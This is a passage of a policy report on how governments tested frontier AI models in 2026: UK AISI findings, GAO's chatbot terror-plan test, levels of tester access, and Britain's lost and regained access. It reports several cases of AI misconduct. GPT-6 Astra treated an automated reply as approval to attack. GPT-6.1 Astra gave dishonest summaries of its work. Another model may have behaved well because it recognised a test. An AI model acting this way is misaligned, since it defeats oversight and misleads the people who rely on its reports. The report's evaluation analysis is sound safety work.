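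The result is harder to interpret because GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which the two older models never did. It received an automatic reply to use its best judgement and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person answering these requests might have refused many of them. But companies increasingly sell agents that work for hours without supervision, and requests from those agents could realistically go unanswered.

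AISI published these results on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release. Socket, a software security company, reports that the system card had already included AISI's findings, although the launch announcement left them out. AISI's post made them much more prominent and let readers compare them with the company's claims.

### What developers did with the findings

None of the 2026 results described here is known to have delayed or cancelled a release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on schedule after AISI had tested it, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests. OpenAI's system card is the only developer publication that AISI's work clearly affected. OpenAI revised the card several times in September. On the 9th it added a warning that good test results do not prove a model reliable in every setting, but it did not credit AISI with that change. The only revision after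 AISI's post of 28 September came a day later and added a section about a new product.

OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, including monitoring for misbehaviour whenever customers let the model use tools. It attributed these measures to the Hugging Face incident, the model's cyber abilities and its experience of using the model internally. AISI's July incident may have contributed, but there is no good evidence that it did.

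The documented responses to that incident mostly concerned testing. OpenAI promised to review how it works with outside testers, including how it handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards and how quickly everyone reports a problem. A review is sensible after what happened, but it could leave AISI less free to test models at their most capable. Anthropic said it would itself study the transcripts of Mythos 5's behaviour.

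The evidence of fixes is better for earlier years. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that its work with the British and American testers had led to real security improvements, including through joint attacks on its safeguards against biological misuse. Its most detailed example came from the American centre, which found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent. According to a February 2026 press report, AISI found several serious weaknesses that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, and the developer fixed them before launch.

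These accounts probably describe real improvements. But they come largely from people with an interest in the partnership looking successful, and the details about biological weapons have to stay secret. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how serious a weakness was, or whether the company would have found it anyway. There may be many more fixes that neither side has announced. In every known case, the company could still launch its product, as it could with the fixes that Brundage and colleagues reported.

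### What AISI can and cannot enforce

AISI is strongest on expertise, one of the five steps from a promise to a consequence. It builds difficult tests and has staff who can run them, despite its mistakes in July. It also gets some findings to people other than the developer. It named Anthropic and OpenAI in its reports when their models misbehaved, and the NCSC turned its results into advice. But the public sometimes learns of findings only after a launch, too late for a warning to affect the decision to release.

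AISI has excellent access while it lasts, but no legal remedy when it does not get a model, as happened with Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. It also has little influence over the wording of safety commitments. In October 2026 AISI published its views on the practices that developers most urgently need. This may lead to clearer promises, but companies can ignore AISI's views. Its tests measure what models do, and someone else has to decide whether a result breaks a promise.

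The most important gap is that AISI cannot fine a developer, require a safeguard or delay a release. One argument for keeping it that way is that companies give AISI unreleased models with the filters off, perhaps partly because a bad result cannot stop a launch. If AISI had a veto, a company might hand over only what the law required and argue about every test. The government could reduce this problem by letting AISI do the testing and giving a separate regulator the power to act, though companies would still know that the regulator would see the results.

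Kyle's proposal would not have closed this gap. As Transformer described it, the law would have required the leading companies to submit their models for testing before release. That would have secured AISI's access, but a company could still have legally released a model that tested badly.

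## What different kinds of access can show

Kyle's proposed law would have guaranteed AISI access to new models, but access can mean anything from having a customer account to working inside the company. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) drew up a scheme that much later work follows. They placed grey-box access, which reveals some of a model's internals, between black-box and white-box access. They also added "outside-the-box" access to documents, training data and the company's own test results. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), an outside regulator who arrives after an incident typically has only black-box access and needs the company's cooperation to get more.

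Researchers disagree about where some of the lines fall. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, as a white-box technique. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count the simpler kind as grey-box. It is more useful to ask what a tester could actually do. The table gives one claim that a tester could check with each kind of access, and one that would remain out of reach:

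| Access | A claim it can check | A claim it cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | The chatbot refuses to help plan an attack | The underlying model does not know how to help |
| The model without its safeguards | The model is no better at hacking than the system card reports | The safeguards will stop a determined customer |
| Written reasoning and activity logs | The agent stayed within its permitted targets during the test | The written reasoning fully explains what the agent did |
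| The model's internals | Safety training removed a dangerous ability instead of hiding it | The company tested this version before releasing it |
| The company's records and staff | The company ran the tests it describes | The model will behave well in situations nobody has tested |

Checking a claim can mean finding it false, which is often much easier than showing that it is true.

### The public product

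Any government can test a public product without the developer's permission. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested four chatbots this way in spring 2026 at Senator Maggie Hassan's request and released its report on 18 November. According to MeriTalk (2026), GAO used survey and web traffic data to select ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It randomly assigned two to a scenario about a mass-casualty attack with explosives and the other two to one about economic damage from an attack on the electrical grid.

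GAO's requests triggered safeguards on all four chatbots, including refusals and account suspensions, but investigators got past them and obtained usable information from each in under 12 hours. They combined it with outside sources and their own experience to write attack plans, then consulted experts and visited sites to check the plans. GAO judged the plans largely viable, though they contained some mistakes. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions inaccurate maps and a proposed date that did not match any scheduled event.

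FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that the developers did not know about GAO's test while it was happening. This is an advantage because, as Casper and colleagues warn, a developer who knows what a black-box test contains can correct the model's answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw. GAO also tested the products that customers were using. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) similarly argues that auditors should have at least black-box access because it produces concrete evidence about the actual system, which a company's description of its policies does not.

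Anthropic made the most important objection, which was that GAO had not measured what the same investigators could have achieved without a chatbot and so could not say how much the chatbots helped. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) quotes GAO as saying that the details "were not novel" but that AI produced in hours what could have taken weeks or months. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work, so the weeks or months are an estimate. The objection weakens any conclusion about how much danger the chatbots add, but it does not help a developer who claims that its chatbot refuses such requests.

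OpenAI complained that GAO's report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators'. Google said that GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said that it moderates accounts differently and that GAO's paid American accounts had a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones. All four companies said their products had improved since the test. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the requests that had produced 325 earlier responses and reported more refusals and safer answers, but nobody outside the company has verified that result.

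GAO could see only what a customer sees. One company suspended an investigator's account after the testing had ended, and two others removed parts of the chat histories. GAO could not determine whether those removals were safety measures or errors, but it probably could have with access to the companies' internal logs.

### How much four tests can prove

GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance, and that its results did not support comparisons between the chatbots. At the 95% confidence level, four successes in four tests are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 100%. If all four tests had the same chance of success, *p*, the chance of four successes was *p*⁴. A 95% confidence interval leaves out 2.5% at each end, so its lower limit is the value of *p* at which *p*⁴ = 0.025.

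Even that range treats GAO's tests as repeats of the same test, when they covered four different products in two scenarios. For any single chatbot, GAO had one success in one attempt, and the same calculation gives a lower limit of 2.5%. The result is enough to refute a claim that a chatbot never gives such help, but it is very weak evidence of how often an investigator would succeed.

The answer also depends on what counts as one attempt. FedScoop reports that GAO submitted more than 300 prompts to one company's chatbot, and that the company described about a third of the answers as benign and another third as refusals. If 1% of a chatbot's answers to such requests are harmful, and each answer is independent of the others, a user who sends 300 requests has a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). OpenAI said that three of ChatGPT's responses, apparently out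 of the 325 it reviewed, fell short of its policies, a rate of about 0.9%. A developer could truthfully say that its chatbot behaves well 99% of the time even though a persistent user would usually get a harmful answer.

Showing that a failure is rare takes many more runs. If a model fails with probability *p* on each independent run, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a value of *p* close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A tester who sees no failures can then say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below roughly 3/*n*. To support a claim that a model misbehaves in fewer than one in 1,000 runs, the tester needs about 3,000 clean ones. Ten clean runs only rule out failure rates above about 26%. (The rule of three is a little too pessimistic for numbers this small and would give 30%.)

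A tester can complete 3,000 runs quickly if each is a single question to a chatbot, although limits on how fast customers can send requests may slow the tester down. Runs with agents take much longer. A typical run in AISI's hardest cyber test took more than 15 hours, so 3,000 of them would take over 45,000 hours. To finish in four days, a tester would need about 500 copies of the model working in parallel.

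More runs do not help much if they are all alike. Three thousand repetitions of one request show only how the model responds to that request, while an attacker will keep looking for a wording that works. Casper and colleagues argue more generally that there are so many possible inputs that testers have to guess which ones matter, and that black-box tests have often missed attacks that get around safeguards. Deeper access can reduce the number of runs needed. A tester who can read the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word can sometimes estimate the chance of a rare answer without waiting for it to appear.

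### The model with its safeguards removed

When a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, a customer cannot tell whether the model could have answered it. Developers can let a tester find out by switching off the filters around the model or by supplying a "helpful-only" version that they have not trained to refuse. Charnock and colleagues classify both as black-box access because the tester still sees only inputs and outputs.

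Testing the model with its safeguards turned off is the natural way to check a promise like the fictional company Larkfield's, because four break-ins would put the model over the company's threshold of three, whatever the public version would do. But the testers would not learn whether the safeguards work. To find that out, they would also have to attack the finished product and, ideally, the filters on their own. An ordinary black-box test of the whole product does not show which layer stopped an attack, so a tester may think the model refused when a filter blocked the attack.

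A low score is also hard to interpret if the testers had little time. Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators can find obvious problems but usually cannot design new tests, build suitable tools for the model or repeat tests that went wrong. They note that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. AISI and Apollo Research, a private testing group, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. During longer testing, however, the developer may keep changing the model, so the version tested may no longer be close to the one customers get.

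### Written reasoning and activity logs

A tester who can read a model's written reasoning has a better chance of telling whether the model could not do a task or chose not to. By reading GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, AISI learned that the model had sometimes recognised that its permission to proceed was an automatic reply, which the final actions alone would not have revealed.

Activity logs record what an agent did, such as the commands it ran and the systems it contacted. They are the best evidence of whether an agent stayed within its limits, since the agent's own summary may be wrong or dishonest, as GPT-6.1 Astra's sometimes was. But logs cover only recorded runs, and they do not show why an agent acted as it did.

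A model's written reasoning does not fully explain its behaviour. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites an experiment on models that reason before answering. Researchers measured an internal signal of the model's intention to refuse and found that it fell sharply partway through the reasoning, before the answer began. Someone who read only the output could not have seen this drop.

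### The model's internals

A tester with white-box access can calculate how small changes to an input would affect a model's output. The tester can then use the results to search automatically for an attack that works, rather than guess which inputs might break the model. Casper and colleagues argue that a model that withstands such attacks warrants more confidence than one that has only withstood black-box attacks.

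Fine-tuning a model can show whether safety training removed an ability or only taught the model not to display it. If a small amount of further training brings the ability back, the developer cannot claim to have removed it. This matters a great deal when customers can fine-tune the model or a thief might steal the weights.

Testers can also look for signs of deception inside the model. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict something about a response, such as whether it is honest. Seth and Sankarapu report one set of experiments in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even at those rates, most flags would be wrong if deception were rare. Among 100,000 responses of which 100 were deceptive, a probe that caught 95% would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 999, so fewer than one flag in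 ten would be correct. The probe would still be useful for deciding which responses a person should read first.

These methods are immature. Seth and Sankarapu, who want governments to use them, acknowledge that one popular technique for breaking a model's activity into understandable parts has done worse than simple probes on practical tasks. A probe meant to detect deception can also respond to something that merely accompanies deception in the examples used to build it. Outside testers rarely have the access that the most successful experiments required.

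### The company's records and staff

No examination of a model can show what its developer did with it. An investigator needs documents and interviews to find out whether Larkfield's safety staff objected to a release, or whether the company had been using the model internally for months. Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors access to a developer's training processes, governance records and staff, and to information about how it uses its computing power.

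Records also make the tests more informative. If a company fully discloses its methods, outsiders can see whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test. Companies often share much less. Charnock and colleagues give the example of OpenAI telling METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That statement had some value, but METR could not use it to find a mistake in OpenAI's tests.

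A dishonest company could withhold or alter its records. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. They describe the lowest level as the peak of current practice and consider the top two not yet feasible. So for now, even an auditor with generous access has to trust the company to some extent.

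### Models that recognise a test

The calculations above assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* goes further, listing as an advantage of black-box audits that their results are guaranteed to match how a system would behave in practice. That claim was too optimistic even in 2024, and it is less plausible now because models can sometimes distinguish tests from real use. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model rarely deceived anyone in Apollo's tests, but it may have behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested.

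Seth and Sankarapu build a broader argument on this problem:

1. Laws and standards increasingly call for evidence that a model lacks certain dangerous properties, such as hidden objectives.
2. Behavioural tests record only what a model does under test conditions.
3. A model that hides a property during a test can produce the same record as a model that never had it.
4. A clean record therefore cannot show that the property is absent.

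The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Suppose a regulator initially thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden objective and would always conceal it in tests. Three thousand clean runs are equally likely whether or not this is true, so the regulator has no reason to change the 5% estimate.

But this holds only if the model is very good at recognising tests. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 1,000 runs when it thinks its actions are real, never when it detects a test, and detects nine tests in ten. Testers would see it misbehave about once in 10,000 runs, so they would need about 30,000 clean runs instead of 3,000 to support the same claim. That is a serious burden, but the tests still provide information. Testers can also make detection harder. GAO's investigators used ordinary accounts on public products, which probably gave the chatbots fewer clues than a laboratory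 exercise would.

The first premise is also questionable. Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, standards and other frameworks, and found none for which independent testers had enough access to check every kind of claim involved. But they checked only four of the 21 against the primary legal text, and they inferred some of the demands they describe from what they think a legal requirement assumes. They accept that a company doesn't have to prove its model has no hidden objectives to comply with a law that requires it to report on catastrophic risks. Their criticism is fairest when officials or companies treat such a report as proof.

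The best reply to their argument is that a test does not have to verify a claim of safety in order to refute it. A single run in which a chatbot helps to plan an attack disproves the claim that it always refuses. A tester who counts four successful break-ins has shown that Larkfield's model crossed the threshold, and nothing hidden inside the model can change that. Seth and Sankarapu largely agree, since they consider behavioural tests sufficient to show that a model has a capability. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, then bad behaviour in a test is stronger evidence still. (There are exceptions. A model may be less careful because it believes that nothing in a simulation is real, which is one possible reading of GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks.)

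This reply is enough when an official wants to catch a company breaking a promise, because that takes only one counterexample and behavioural tests are well suited to finding one. It is not enough when an official has to certify a model as safe before its release. Certification needs evidence that something is absent, and Seth and Sankarapu are right that clean test results may not supply it.

Seth and Sankarapu consider the opposing view that regulators could rely on better tests and careful written arguments, as they do for aircraft and medical devices. They reply that engineers understand how aircraft can fail much better than how AI models can, and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft will meet. This distinction is fair, but it also counts against relying on model internals, because the methods for examining them are newer and the ways those methods fail are even less well understood.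 They concede that probes might replace one kind of overconfidence with another. If a trial of their methods fails, they think governments should ask developers to provide evidence for narrower claims.

### When a passed test looks like an endorsement

GAO's four successes gave the public reason to worry, but the public should not have been reassured if GAO had failed to get a usable plan from any of the four chatbots. The press could then have accurately reported that all four had passed a federal terrorism test, and many readers would have concluded that they were safe. But by the same calculation as before, no successes in four attempts would have been compatible with a true success rate as high as 60%.

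Accountants call part of this problem the audit expectation gap, the difference between what auditors can verify and what readers of financial statements expect them to have verified. Government involvement in a test probably widens the gap, because few readers will know whether the government's staff had the model's weights for a month or a customer account for an afternoon. Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should disclose their access and methods, since nobody can properly interpret the results without that information. Testers could describe their access briefly by citing one of the three levels proposed by Charnock and colleagues, which run from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information.

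A passed test also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its model or the software around it. They recommend that each conclusion state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when they no longer apply. The developers made much the same point to GAO when they said that it had tested older versions of their products. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) repeats OpenAI's comment that the tests took place months earlier and that it had considerably improved its safeguards since then. This objection would apply equally to tests that the older versions passed.

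### Why deeper access costs more

A tester with a customer account can learn little that a competitor could not, but each further kind of access exposes something more valuable. Charnock and colleagues explain that someone who can read the model's word probabilities may be able to infer its size and parts of its design. Access to activations and to the signals used in training makes it easier to reconstruct some of the weights. A helpful-only model could help a malicious tester carry out a real cyberattack, and a list of weaknesses in the filters would be useful to anyone who stole it. Testers who work with several developers may also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

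Developers have an obvious reason to emphasise the risk of leaks. Casper and colleagues mention that Google, while lobbying on the European Union's AI law in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. They call this unsubstantiated. But the risk is real, and governments that want more access need to show that they can manage it.

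Some precautions are common in other industries, such as background checks, accounts that expire, logs of everything a tester opens, and rooms where people can read documents but not take them away. Others are technical, such as keeping the weights on the developer's own servers and letting testers run white-box methods through a controlled connection. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access, because testers can do almost everything except copy the model. It may be the most practical compromise for a government body, although the developer has to build the connection and assign staff to support it.

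Secure enclaves could further reduce the need for trust. An enclave is protected hardware that runs agreed software on confidential data without letting its users take the data out. Seth and Sankarapu propose a trial in which a company would make a narrow claim, such as that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. The company would support the claim with three kinds of evidence: a probe, an experiment that disables the parts of the model responsible for refusing, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent body would set the pass mark in advance. A verifier would reproduce the evidence inside the enclave and publish the outcome, including any failure.

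The main obstacle to testing models in enclaves is model size. Seth and Sankarapu think that probes and smaller experiments could already run in enclaves on models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that include the weights. For models with more than 405 billion, they consider the full set of tests impractical for now because enclaves would slow the work too much. The models that governments most want to examine are therefore likely to be the hardest to examine this way.

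Charnock and colleagues believe that developers can manage most of the drawbacks of wider access, and that the benefits may outweigh them. They point out that companies already agree to outside assessments that no law requires. But a leak would hurt the developer, while much of the benefit of a thorough test goes to the public, so a company that sets its own terms will probably offer less access than the public would want.

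## How Britain lost and regained access to American models

A company that sets its own terms can also withhold access entirely. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without first giving it to AISI. Later that month the press reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. By mid-October a British minister had announced that AISI had the latest models. AISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, so companies could withhold and restore access without breaking them.

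### A release without British testing

Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1, which has relaxed safeguards, only to approved partners. In its announcement, Anthropic limited these to "a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was coordinating with the US government to add more at home and abroad as quickly as possible. It did not explain there why AISI was not among the first. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic had never before left AISI out of its pre-release testing. The Financial Times, which broke the story about a week after the launch, reported that unnamed British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies.

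Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, gave its account in a September letter to a parliamentary committee. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes the letter as saying that Anthropic had "made clear" at the launch that no organisation outside the United States had the model. De Zoete also wrote that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same week. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes him as writing that AISI's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps".

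This is a fair point, since AISI can't test every model and may not need to. But an update can matter a great deal, as AISI had found in May with Mythos Preview. Testing Mythos 5.1 could also have shown whether Anthropic had fixed the problem with its predecessor, Mythos 5, which had caused most of the trouble in AISI's July incident.

### The White House request

Politico reported the White House's request on 24 September. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, writes that it came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which handles cybersecurity policy for the president. Politico cited two unnamed sources, a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply. Since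 the sources include officials in both governments, the White House probably did make the request, but its exact wording and date are not public.

The American official said that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared their models with partners. This is a sensible reason for a short delay, because a model that finds flaws in software is dangerous to anyone who has not yet fixed them. But if the American review lasts until the model's release, British testers get the model too late to influence that release, and Britain has less time to fix its own systems.

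The same official told Politico that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra, unless American testers had already finished with the model. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* described the request as a change of policy.

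It is also unclear which models the request affected. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied, citing Mythos 5.1 as evidence, but Anthropic has not confirmed that it acted because of the request. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days before Politico's story. Other reports of the request do not name those models.

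Anthropic could refuse the request, but it had good reason to take it seriously. The US Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) recounts that in June the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models, and that the company had to disable both models worldwide within hours.

### What Narayan announced

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, was in New York for the United Nations General Assembly in the week of Politico's report, and used the trip to argue that AISI should have a leading role in AI safety. He met President Trump on 22 September. On 11 October, The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in a speech at Imperial College London that Britain had been working with the US government and the developers "to retain access" to the most powerful models before their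 release. He credited talks in New York and a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which matches the time between Politico's story and The Telegraph's. The gap was almost six weeks if counted from the release of Mythos 5.1.

Narayan's use of "retain" is interesting because, according to The Indian Express, ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. Some press reports described a wider loss. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that the Trump administration had blocked access for all testing bodies outside the United States, whereas Politico had described a request to two companies about one British body.

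Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google was not one of the two companies in Politico's report, so this example did not show that the White House had changed its mind. Better evidence came in November, when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released it. It remains unclear whether AISI ever received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 or tested the company's Opus 5.5 before its launch. Narayan did not say whether American officials would still review each model first, or for how long.

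Bloomberg asked Narayan whether the arrangement would last. He answered that a country reliant on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to Bloomberg's report, carried by NDTV Profit. He added that he was very confident AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models.

### Depending on a company and its government

Anthropic may have been willing to let AISI test its model, as it had several times before, and may have held back to avoid a conflict with its own government. This differs from the usual worry about voluntary access, which is that a company with something to hide will turn the testers away. Britain has no leading developer of its own (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company). To test a frontier model before release, AISI therefore needs the developer's consent and, in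 practice, the US government's.

AISI's expertise did not stop it from losing access, although it was probably one reason the White House relented. AISI also could not complain of a broken promise, because a general promise of outside testing does not guarantee access for any particular tester. American organisations had vetted Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic could still say that outsiders had examined it.

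The day after Narayan's speech, OpenAI and Anthropic told the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee how they would respond to a British warning about one of their models. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI said the company could pause a model's training or deployment, or decide not to release it, if AISI or the intelligence services warned about it. Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic said his company would withdraw a model if those bodies presented convincing evidence that it was dangerous. Both said their companies do not always control models that other companies host.

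If the companies keep their word, AISI's findings could have serious consequences without any new law. But the companies would decide which evidence is convincing, and AISI needs access to a model to gather evidence about it.

### Five proposed remedies

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access as one of ten gaps in British protections. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises the committee's plan. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, and AISI would provide technical evidence. A new regulator, separate from AISI, could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training, and delay or ban a model's deployment.

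A statutory right would make a refusal unlawful, and the committee's plan would also add a consequence for a bad test result. The main objection is that Parliament cannot overrule Washington. If American law forbade Anthropic to share a model and British law required it, Anthropic would probably obey the country where it has its headquarters and most of its staff. The law could still help against an informal request like the one in September, because a company could tell the White House that it had a legal duty to let AISI test its models. American officials would then have to issue a formal order, which is a bigger step against an ally than asking a company privately.

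Britain could instead let developers refuse testing but bar them from selling untested models in the country. The committee's proposed regulator could do this with its power to prohibit deployment. This is easier to enforce than a general right to test, because Britain controls its own market but not the weights. But it would not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering to British customers. A ban would also deprive British companies of tools their competitors have, including tools for defending their networks. Developers would know this and might expect Britain to give in first.

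**Domestic capacity.** Narayan said in October that he would not accept a future in which Britain depends on technologies "it cannot understand or control". Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June that the government was investing £1.6 billion in sovereign AI. Of this, £500 million was for British AI firms and £1.1 billion for a plan to develop AI hardware.

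A British frontier developer would be subject to British law and would give the government models that no foreign state could withhold. But it would not give AISI access to American models, which many people in Britain would presumably keep using. The funding may also be far too small. Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey argue that competing directly with the United States and China is nearly impossible. They would rather have Britain run frontier models on local infrastructure to protect itself from a "foreign kill switch". That might keep a released model working during a dispute, but it wouldn't give AISI access to an unreleased one.

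Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other. This would address what happened in September most directly, because the reported obstacle was a government. A written agreement could set a deadline for the American review, after which AISI would receive the model. But Britain would have little recourse if a president ignored the agreement, and American officials could always cite national security.

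Burnham has called for a "single set of global principles and standards", and Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wants a treaty on the safe development of superintelligence, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. Common rules could reduce countries' fear of falling behind less careful rivals, and could give every member's testers some recognised status. But they would do little for AISI unless the United States joined, and Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

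Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should also reduce its dependence on early access by supporting Britain's private testing industry and researching ways to verify claims about AI systems. They note that evaluators in several countries, including the United States, already use Inspect, AISI's testing software. Such work would keep AISI useful during another dispute, but Inspect is open source, so Britain could not easily withhold it as a bargaining chip. Private British testers would also need access to the models.

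The statutory right and the guarantee between governments look the most useful of these proposals, and they work best together. The statutory right would help when a company is reluctant or its government merely disapproves, and the guarantee would reduce the risk of a formal American ban.

### Where British law stands

As of early December 2026, the government had still not committed to a law requiring developers to give AISI their models. In May Narayan told the Commons that the government wanted robust regulation "at the point of use" (Westminster Brief). That approach regulates particular uses of AI, such as in medicine or finance, more than the development of models. After the Hugging Face incident, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Her letter is dated 4 September, before the press had reported on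 Mythos 5.1 (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the chair of the business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

In his October speech Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The nearest opportunity was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which had reached the House of Lords. The government plans to amend it to address AI-powered threats and the loss of control over AI systems, including by having serious incidents and near misses reported. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats* that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She warned that even the duty to report incidents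 might apply only to the operators of essential services affected by them.

Byrne said after the hearing on 13 October that senior officials had admitted the government "has still not decided how or when it will act". His committee wants its bill in the next parliamentary session. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has proposed a separate bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and make the government monitor and restrict its precursors. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the campaign group ControlAI drafted Sobel's bill. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's support, and this one would not give AISI early access to models built abroad.

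Parliament has also had trouble getting information from developers. Byrne asked Anthropic for the full version of a report by METR on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic refused on 4 December because the redacted parts contained commercially sensitive material that could help its competitors. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) replied the same day that this justified not publishing the material, but did not justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in confidence. He gave the company until 11 December to send a copy.

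## The American testing centre and its voluntary agreements

The US testing centre was almost three years old when the White House asked, in September 2026, for American officials to see new models before British testers did. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It had skilled testers and agreements with five leading developers, but no permanent director, and since June it had been under orders to stop publishing its assessments.

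### Three names in three years

President Biden set up the US AI Safety Institute through an executive order in 2023. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand*, the institute's mission was to lead American work on AI safety and trust, including by evaluating advanced models.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations" had for too long been justified as national security, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The centre's work changed less than his remarks suggest. It still had to make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for national security risks, now with a focus on "demonstrable risks" in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

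CAISI was also to assess rival countries' AI systems, including for hidden backdoors, and to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The second task is awkward for a body that also tests American companies' models, because a damaging test result would weaken its case for lighter regulation abroad.

NIST also runs a consortium of outside organisations, which started in 2024 with about 200 industry partners. The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026) reports that NIST dropped "Safety" from the consortium's name too, and shifted the group's focus to innovation and adoption. The consortium's six task groups still work on measurement and evaluation.

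By mid-October 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered federal agencies in late September to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes him as saying that the new term better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the order defines the term as the same technologies that federal law already calls AI, so the new name did not expand what the centre had to test.

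### What developers agreed to

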